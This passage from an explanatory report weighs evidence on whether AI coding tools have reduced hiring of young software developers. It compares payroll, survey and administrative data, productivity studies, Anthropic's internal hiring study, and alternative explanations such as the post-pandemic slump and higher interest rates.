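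The 5% fall in the workforce of the computer systems design industry since March 2023 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an industry total is a poor substitute for a count of developers. Crane and Soto found that only about a third of coders work in IT services. The rest work for banks, manufacturers, government and other employers, and the industry's workforce also includes many people who don't write code.

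### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated yearly hiring and separation rates for each age group and level of exposure to find out which of the two explains the gap.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at all ages and levels of AI exposure. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If companies had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, that rate should have risen in the exposed occupations, or at least fallen less. The employment gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged after 2022.

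Workers also leave an age group by getting older, so the number aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 depended almost entirely on whom companies had hired since ChatGPT came out.

The gap may reflect a general hiring slowdown. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, whereas a warehouse worker may start at 18. If all employers cut hiring equally, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would shrink more in exposed jobs, even if AI played no part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and another among workers aged 18 to 21, for whom hiring patterns in the two kinds of job are more alike. These findings make it less likely that a slowdown explains the whole gap, though the figures for 18 to 21-year-olds are volatile.

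They also checked whether young workers had moved between exposure groups or aged out of the young age group faster than before, and found no meaningful change in either. Evidence on layoffs outside their sample is more mixed. They cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

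### Pay has changed less than employment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that employers were offering young workers less, as might be expected if they wanted fewer of them. After adjusting for inflation, average base pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI and across age groups.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if the mix of staff changes. Suppose a company employs five developers on $120,000 and five beginners on $80,000, an average of $100,000. If three beginners leave and are not replaced, the average rises to about $108,600. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure.

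Software developers are a partial exception. Base pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. Firms may have cut their lowest-paid junior jobs first, as in the example. Another possible explanation is that fewer young people wanted the jobs, which would raise pay and reduce hiring.

The pay data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. A firm could offer a graduate much less by giving fewer shares, without changing base pay. The finding is therefore weaker for software than for occupations paid mainly in salary. Pay may also adjust more slowly than hiring, because employers are reluctant to cut wages.

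### Automating and complementary uses of AI

Exposure scores do not distinguish occupations where AI does the work from those where it helps people do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to give each occupation separate scores for automation, complementary use and total use of Claude. They estimated how each score related to employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026, holding the other two constant.

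Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. The other two scores had no statistically clear relationship with young workers' employment. The link with automation weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew about 2.4 percentage points faster in occupations with a complementary-use score one standard deviation higher.

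Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on how AI might affect employment. When they used newer releases of the index, the automation result was similar, at 8.4 points, but the results for complementary use were mixed. The evidence that automating use is associated with fewer young workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that complementary use protects them.

Both results have two limitations. The index describes how people used Claude in 2025 and 2026, but employment of young workers began to fall in 2023, when the tools were different and most people used them less. The regression compares occupations, so every developer gets the same scores. It can't show whether young developers do better at companies that use AI as an assistant than at companies that delegate whole tasks to it, which is what an applicant would want to know.

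### Why the headline moved from 13% to 19%

The study's headline has grown with each version, but the versions do not measure the same thing.

| Data up to | Headline figure | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Regression that adjusts for changes at each firm |
| September 2025 | 16% | Regression that adjusts for changes at each firm |
| June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth rates |
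| July 2025, recalculated | 15% | Simple comparison of growth rates |

The regression compares workers within the same firm, so if a company cut all its hiring by a tenth, only the extra fall in exposed jobs would be attributed to exposure. The simple comparison makes no such adjustment. It showed a gap of 15% in July 2025, so about two of the six points between 13% and 19% come from the change of measure, and the other four from the gap widening over the following eleven months.

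Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. That is true, but the regression has also become less reliable. In August 2025, it estimated that young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 11.7 log points (about 11%) lower. With the same rules for selecting firms and the revised data, the estimate is 5.3 log points (about 5%) and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%.

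Looser rules for selecting firms give statistically significant falls of about 7% and 11% in the two groups. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside the sample. The evidence that the gap has widened is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gap between colleagues at the same firm.

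They also improved the table that matches ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores, and they filled in missing occupations. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers, so the researchers now use the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there is none, the next later one.

The second change affects the size of the fall. Without filled-in titles, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was 8% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. With titles filled in from both earlier and later ones, it was 12% lower. Using later titles may exaggerate falls, because they can add workers to the 2022 count but not to the June 2026 count, where the data end. This should happen in every exposure group, so the gap between groups should be less affected than the fall itself. The researchers found the same general pattern with and without the filled-in titles.

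### What national surveys find

The Current Population Survey, a government survey of about 60,000 households, is the best-known monthly source on US employment, but it is too small to measure employment of young developers reliably. Between 2021 and 2026, it included only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. Employment estimates for a group that small often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next, so a real fall of 20% over three years would be hard to see.

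The American Community Survey is much larger but is published annually, with a delay, and its latest figures are for 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to compare employment growth between 2022 and 2024 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. In the ADP sample, growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group. In the survey it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so the survey alone does not establish that there was a gap.

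Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, hardly changed the result. The two sources differ mainly by industry:

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Exposure gap, ADP (points) | Exposure gap, survey (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing and other goods | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
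| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The sources agree closely on the first row, which covers software companies, consultancies and banks. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than the others. The ADP sample overrepresents the sector with the largest gap and underrepresents the sector where the survey shows the opposite, so its overall figure is probably too high for the whole economy.

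The first row is more relevant to developers than the total. Its 21-point gap reflects an 8% fall in employment of young workers in the sector's most exposed jobs and a 13% rise in the least exposed ones, according to the survey. The most exposed jobs also include accountants and receptionists, so the row supports the direction of the finding about developers but doesn't confirm its size.

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey's methods. In 2024, the US Census Bureau changed how it weights responses, after revising its estimates of immigration, and warned users against comparing totals across years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the gap in the survey grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still only about a third of the gap in the ADP sample.

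### Government payroll records and new job starts

Administrative records are a better check than surveys because employers report them for all their staff. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used these records to track employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state. In the fifth of combinations most exposed to AI, young employment fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries. The decline appeared in most sectors and came mainly from fewer hires.

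This is the strongest outside support for the payroll study, since it uses different records and a different group of employers and reaches a similar conclusion about hiring. But Tucker sorts people by industry instead of occupation. A developer at a hospital counts as a hospital worker and a receptionist at a software company counts as a software worker, so the paper cannot measure how many young developers lost out on jobs. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

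Tucker finds that the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because the number of young workers had shrunk. Suppose an industry employs 100 young workers, two in five leave the group each year, and employers hire 40 replacements, a hiring rate of 40%. If employers cut hiring to 30 a year, the rate drops to 30% at first. But the group then shrinks towards 75, and the rate climbs back towards 40% (30 out of 75), even though employers are still hiring a quarter fewer young workers than before.

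Unemployment figures are more reassuring. SIEPR, Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds that since 2022 unemployment among workers of all ages has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the weak job market for young people to causes other than AI, since unemployment has risen for young workers both with and without degrees.

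Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to beginners. Surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a developer does not count as an unemployed developer. Someone who gives up and returns to university or takes a job in a shop does not count either.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, used the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in successive months, to measure how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. About 2% a month started one in occupations with no measured exposure to AI, and this rate did not change. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, averaging 14% below its 2022 level. Workers over 25 saw no such fall, and unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

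The 14% is only just statistically significant. It also measures new job starts, so it can't be compared directly with Tucker's 12% or the payroll study's 19%, which measure how many people are in work. Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation on Anthropic's scale, but the estimate covers all highly exposed jobs together. Massenkoff and McCrory add that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or returned to education, and that surveys record job changes less accurately than employment.

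Anthropic sells the tools whose effects the paper measures, so it has an interest in the answer, though a fall in hiring is not the most convenient result for it. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts on 8 March 2026 because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped, so people who read the paper before then may have the finding backwards.

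## Why would AI tools reduce demand for beginners in particular?

Employers have hired fewer beginners since AI coding tools spread, even though a tool that makes beginners more productive should make them more worth hiring. One possible reason is that customers don't want enough extra software to keep everyone busy. Another is that the tools do the work beginners used to do and leave people with the work that needs experience. Employment of older developers has grown, which fits the second explanation better than the first. However, most of the evidence that work has shifted in this way comes from counts of code, and the most detailed study of one employer's hiring comes from a company that sells the tools.

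### Productivity and the number of jobs

Suppose AI tools let each developer produce A times as much software per hour. Each unit of software then needs 1/A as much labour. The price falls to 1/A of its old level if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.

How much more software customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, sales grow to A^e times their old level. Multiplying sales by the labour per unit gives the total labour needed:

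labour = A^e × (1/A) = A^(e − 1)

If developers become twice as productive (A = 2), the results are:

| Price elasticity (e) | Software sold (before = 1) | Labour needed (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The same tool therefore removes 29% of the work in one case and adds 41% in the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point in a footnote to their payroll study.

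The elasticity may also differ between employers. A hospital that needs one booking system won't buy two just because the price has halved. A software company that cuts its prices may win customers from rivals, so demand for its own products is more elastic than demand for software in general. If firms keep the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, sales don't rise and the labour needed drops to 1/A of its previous level, or half in this example.

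This model has only one kind of developer, so it can explain why developers as a whole gain or lose work but not why a 23-year-old does worse than a 45-year-old.

### When the tool does only part of the job

A more realistic model separates routine coding, which means turning a clear instruction into working code, from design and review. Design means deciding what to build and how the parts fit together, and review means checking code before it goes into use. Juniors have traditionally done much of the routine coding, and seniors most of the design and review.

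Suppose a new feature takes 60 hours of junior coding at $50 an hour and 40 hours of senior design and review at $100 an hour, so it costs $7,000. If AI tools cut the coding to 20 hours and leave the senior work unchanged, the cost falls to $5,000. If firms pass on the saving, the number of features sold grows by a factor of (7,000 ÷ 5,000)^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand.

| | Before AI | After, e = 0.5 | After, e = 1.5 |
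|---|---|---|---|
| Features sold | 100 | 118 | 166 |
| Junior hours | 6,000 | 2,370 | 3,310 |
| Senior hours | 4,000 | 4,730 | 6,630 |

With the lower elasticity, junior work falls by 61% and senior work rises by 18%. With the higher one, junior work falls by 45% and senior work rises by 66%. Total hours then hardly change (about 9,900, down from 10,000), so a count of all developers would not show the loss of junior work. Junior hours would rise only if sales more than tripled, which would take an elasticity of about 3.3.

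The numbers are invented, and the result depends on assuming that juniors do only routine coding, that the tools cost nothing and that each feature still needs 40 hours of senior time. If juniors learn to direct agents and check the output, they can take on some of the work that is growing. If software takes over review too, seniors lose their advantage. A shortage of seniors would also raise their pay and make features more expensive.

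### Much more code, slightly more software

If people still have to do the design and review, AI tools should increase the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Choosing the match from the previous year avoids a comparison group full of people already using AI privately.

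The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. A release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

| Stage of the work | Activity after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
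|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The labour-demand model's prediction depends on the stage used to measure A. If A is 2.8, as for commits, labour falls to 0.60 at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 1.67 at 1.5. If A is 1.3, as for releases, labour falls only to 0.88 and rises only to 1.14 at the same elasticities. A firm that cut staff in line with its commit counts would cut far too many.

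Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI helps to produce and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two must go together in fixed proportions, as in the invented example, and a high value means that either will do. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions. The general formula, with equal weights on the two inputs for simplicity, is:

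output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. Once code is unlimited, output grows in proportion to human effort, so 10% more reviewing yields 10% more software. This is why abundant code can increase demand for people who are good at the later stages. However, Demirer and colleagues do not show that those people are senior, because their model treats human effort as a single input.

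They also looked for extra demand from users in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. This weakens the hope that cheaper software will create enough demand to employ everyone, at least in consumer apps. The marketplaces don't include software that companies buy or write for themselves, where much of the industry works.

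In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use the analytics platform Jellyfish. After a firm adopted coding agents, it produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks it completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at these firms, though their estimate for engineers is imprecise.

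*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company was close to the target ten months later. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they kept using it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The study did not measure releases, so its result covers only the middle of the production chain. The paper describes the company as an unusually favourable case because it gave developers unlimited use of the tools.

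Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect among tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. Those who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

Unlike reviewers in the Jellyfish data, those at the company in He and colleagues' study increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. If that continues, firms may need less human review than they thought, and the extra demand for senior developers would shrink.

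Beginners and AI agents both need experienced developers to check their work, and those developers have limited time. Suppose a beginner finishes four tasks a week and takes up 5 hours of an experienced developer's time. If each of an agent's tasks takes an hour to check, the developer could check five of them in the same 5 hours. The company would get more done without the beginner, even if the beginner worked for free. But if the beginner needed only 3 hours of help, the developer could check only three agent tasks in that time, and the company would get more done with the beginner. Employers' interest in beginners may therefore depend less on how fast they write code than on how much supervision they need for each finished task.

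### Which developers gain most

Lower demand for beginners would be puzzling if AI tools help them more than experts. The evidence that they do is strong for some occupations but mixed for software. He and colleagues' review of earlier research found that gains in writing and customer support went mainly to less experienced workers. In coding, early randomised trials found that developers with AI finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. Most of the early research tested autocomplete and chatbots, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

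Newer studies disagree about who benefits most. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, though developers who rarely post code on GitHub may still be very experienced. He and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between seniority levels, and they cite another study in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers. They also cite evidence that skill in evaluating and debugging AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap.

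If juniors gain as much as seniors from AI agents, a beginner with an agent could be well worth the salary, and some companies have decided to hire more juniors. But He and colleagues counted pull requests by author, so a junior who produces twice as many gets credit for all of them, even though someone else has to do the extra reviewing.

The best-known negative result comes from a study METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 20% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They knew these projects well, which may have left the tools less to contribute. METR tested no beginners, so the result can't show whether beginners or experts gain more.

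It is also out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones who gain most from the tools, so their absence makes the measured gain too small. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" on the size of the increase (METR, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

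In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data and found that AI made developers 6% faster on average. The gain was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, but the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. All of these figures are probably too low because developers who would have gained more from AI tended to stay out of the experiment.

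Timing single tasks has become a poor way to measure how AI tools affect productivity because, as METR notes, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A task might take an hour longer with an agent while the developer finishes two others.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would replace juniors' work and not seniors' because juniors rely mostly on codified knowledge, while seniors also have tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and can be taught, such as the rules of a programming language or the standard way to sort a list. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working with experienced people. For example, a developer may know that a small change to the payment system tends to break the monthly invoices without ever having seen that written down.

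Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge, which can be written down, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer, so they compete with the model. A developer with fifteen years' experience has both kinds and can use the model to get more done. Beginners' tasks are also often easy to check, which makes them easier to automate.

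Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by scoring occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. They based the codified score on the formal education a job requires and on subjects and activities learned in class, such as mathematics, law and data analysis. They based the tacit score on required work experience, on-the-job training and things people learn by doing, such as mechanical knowledge, coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

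The first of these links is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, but the link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers remains significant. The evidence is therefore weaker for the part of the theory that explains why beginners lose work.

This doesn't refute the theory, because required education is a main component of the codified score, and controlling for it removes much of what the score measures. But the data don't show whether AI tools replaced what graduates learned at university or some other change hurt graduates at the same time.

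Mechanical knowledge raises the tacit score, so some of the growth for experienced workers may come from skilled trades, where language models matter little.

### A company that studied its own staff

Unlike occupation scores, a company's own records can show what happens inside a team. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) reports that between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff.

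The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and in-depth interviews with 17 employees, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Both falls are in shares, and the company was growing quickly. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If the figures cover roughly the same period, they imply these numbers for every 100 people at the start:

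| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 300 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 |
| Other technical staff | 48 | 144 |

The number of junior technical staff at Anthropic would have almost doubled while the number of other technical staff tripled. Anthropic gave most of its new technical jobs to people with more experience.

The timing of the fall in demand for juniors fits the arrival of better agents. Job adverts for juniors fell particularly sharply after December 2025. In January, staff in core technical teams began to discuss lower demand for juniors, and by April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software engineers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. A majority of the managers said AI had changed the skills they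 hired for.

Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise in a particular area. This slightly modifies the tacit-knowledge account. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that seniors are not in demand for their deeper specialist knowledge. He thinks Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks that juniors used to get, but not yet with decisions about what to do.

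Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the limit on what agents can produce. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour a person worked. Yet *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for someone to reply. The share of sessions that employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a 168-hour week.

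These figures illustrate the shortage of attention, but they don't measure its cost. Companies don't pay agents a salary, so leaving one idle may cost very little, and nobody needs to read every line an agent writes. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The evidence on output is better. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 192 engineers who adopted agents added much more code than 74 who did not. Developers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. The researchers acknowledge that adoption wasn't random, so the keenest or most productive engineers may have adopted first, and that more code is not necessarily better or more useful to the business.

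That comparison concerns code. The closest the study comes to testing the effect on hiring is a comparison of roles within Anthropic, which found that the number of junior staff grew more slowly where people used Claude for more complex work. The cause could run the other way, because a team with few juniors may have more complex work to give Claude. Anthropic also became much better known over the period and may have attracted more experienced applicants, which could have lowered its share of junior staff even if the tools had not changed. The study did not compare Anthropic with a similar company that used less AI.

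Anthropic has a financial interest in finding that Claude does the work of junior engineers, because that helps sell Claude to employers. The study also appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, quotes the Yale social scientist Julián Posada, who said the report reflects the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares". He also objected that no outside auditor had assessed it. The research engineer Dylan Baker called it "shortsighted" to hand development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

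The study also acknowledges that none of Anthropic's measures to protect staff, such as moving people out of threatened roles, addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. Peter McCrory, a co-author, had written in July that Anthropic's research showed no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026). Both can be true because Anthropic is one small company that uses AI far more heavily than most employers.

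### Startups and other employers

Evidence from other employers is more limited but consistent with the payroll records. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All the companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't show how much hiring fell or whether AI was the reason.

Hyunjin Kim of INSEAD and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School studied startups that went through the Y Combinator programme between 2020 and 2024, along with a broader set of US startups with venture capital. They call a startup AI-native if it uses AI both to make its staff more productive and in its products. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that these companies were 25% smaller than other startups. Their share of entry-level workers was about 15% lower,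 and their share of senior workers was 20% higher.

The 15% is a difference in the entry-level share of staff, although the headline describes it as a difference in hiring. If 20% of the workers at an ordinary startup are entry-level, about 17% would be at an AI-native one. AI-native startups are also smaller, so the difference in the number of entry-level workers is larger. If an ordinary startup has 100 employees, 20 of them entry-level, an AI-native one would have 75, about 13 of them entry-level. That is about a third fewer entry-level workers. These figures cover workers of all kinds, not only developers.

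AI-native startups had similar valuations to other startups, so investors did not value them less for employing fewer people. The comparison cannot show that AI caused the difference in staffing, because founders who build a company around AI may prefer small, senior teams anyway. The share of managers was also about 15% lower, which suggests that these companies have fewer layers in general, not just fewer beginners.

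## How much of the decline is due to AI?

Between 2020 and 2022, US software employers went through a hiring boom, a move to remote work, a change in how they could deduct developers' salaries from tax, and the start of the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Any of these could have reduced the hiring of beginners even without AI. But an explanation that replaces AI would have to account for three patterns in the payroll records: young workers in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than young workers in other jobs, older workers in the same exposed jobs have not, and the gap was still widening in June 2026.

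### The end of the pandemic boom

During the pandemic people moved much of their spending online, and companies hired developers to serve them. When restrictions eased, some of that spending moved back, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022. According to Crane and Soto, official figures collected from employers show that employment in the US software industry grew by 8.8% a year before the pandemic and by 10.4% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, and has barely grown since. They find that employment in industries with many programmers is now about what you would expect given its growth before the pandemic and what happened to other industries.

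If employers were only correcting for having hired too many people, the correction should have stopped once employment was back to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this with firms whose payroll records go back to January 2018. They compared employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth:

| Date | Relative position of the most exposed jobs (2018–2019 = 0) |
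|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | about +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 points |

The relative position of exposed jobs fell by about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level. (The regression estimate for the period since November 2022 is 18 points; the difference is due to rounding.) Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that a return to normal cannot explain the 17-point drop, because the fall continued for more than three years after the pandemic gain had gone.

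This argument works well for exposed jobs in general but less well for software. Exposed jobs peaked relative to other jobs in mid-2020, when restaurants and shops were closed and office workers kept their jobs. Software adverts didn't peak until February 2022. So the 13 points mostly reflect how well office work survived the lockdowns, and their disappearance by November 2022 doesn't mean that software companies had worked off their surplus by then.

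Companies that hired too many graduates in 2021 may also be hiring fewer beginners than normal until some of those workers, now about 27, leave. If so, there should be a bulge of workers in their late twenties, but the records don't show one. Among 26 to 30-year-olds, employment grew about 5 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs, a difference that is not statistically significant.

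Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, so the software slump can't have caused the gap in other occupations. But this test can't show how much of the 20% fall in young developers' employment came from the slump, because it excludes them.

### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Software projects cost money now and earn it later, so employers drop some of them when borrowing becomes more expensive. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), makes the fullest case for interest rates as an explanation of the decline. Google sells AI tools and would benefit if the public stopped blaming AI for the weak job market, but the paper's evidence can be checked against other work.

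They counted US job adverts collected by Lightcast and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

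They also argue that employment fell sooner than companies' adoption of AI would explain. Nearly half of the decline that the payroll study reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own systems until March 2023, and the version with security assurances for large companies came out that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. The argument is more convincing for customer service than for software, because individual developers could use Copilot or a chatbot without waiting for a company-wide system.

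Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates could hurt the young most because a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first, as its members grow older and nobody replaces them. Such a freeze would look like discrimination against beginners. They add that adverts for junior and senior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022.

That last finding seems to contradict Westby and colleagues, who used adverts from the same company and found that junior software vacancies fell by 14% relative to senior ones. But the two studies define junior differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's own labels, which it infers from job titles and descriptions, while Westby and colleagues used the years of experience that employers asked for. If employers kept the title "software engineer" but asked for another year of experience, Westby and colleagues'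 measure would change and Lightcast's labels might not. Iscenko and Curto Millet also looked at all exposed occupations, while Westby and colleagues looked at software.

The Stanford researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. It found that jobs more exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the latest version of the payroll study, controlling for this sensitivity changes the 18-point estimate by only a tenth of a point.

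The estimates of interest-rate sensitivity date from before 2020 and mostly capture how rates affect industries that make physical goods. They may miss what happened to software companies in 2022, when investors became less willing to pay for growth. They also treat workers of all ages alike. The timing since then is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because rates levelled off and then fell while the gap kept widening. A supporter of that explanation could answer that the hiring freeze has outlasted the high rates that caused it. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo still attributes the shortage of entry-level jobs to a market with little hiring or firing. But young workers' employment in jobs less exposed to AI has grown by about 10% since November 2022, so the freeze can't have been equally severe across all jobs.

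When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other changes at each firm, the fall in jobs exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The same kind of regression has since become less reliable, so the 2024 date is uncertain.

### Signs of trouble before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for the start of the decline in three other sources. The first was monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, which they divided by employment in each occupation and state to estimate a worker's risk of claiming benefits.

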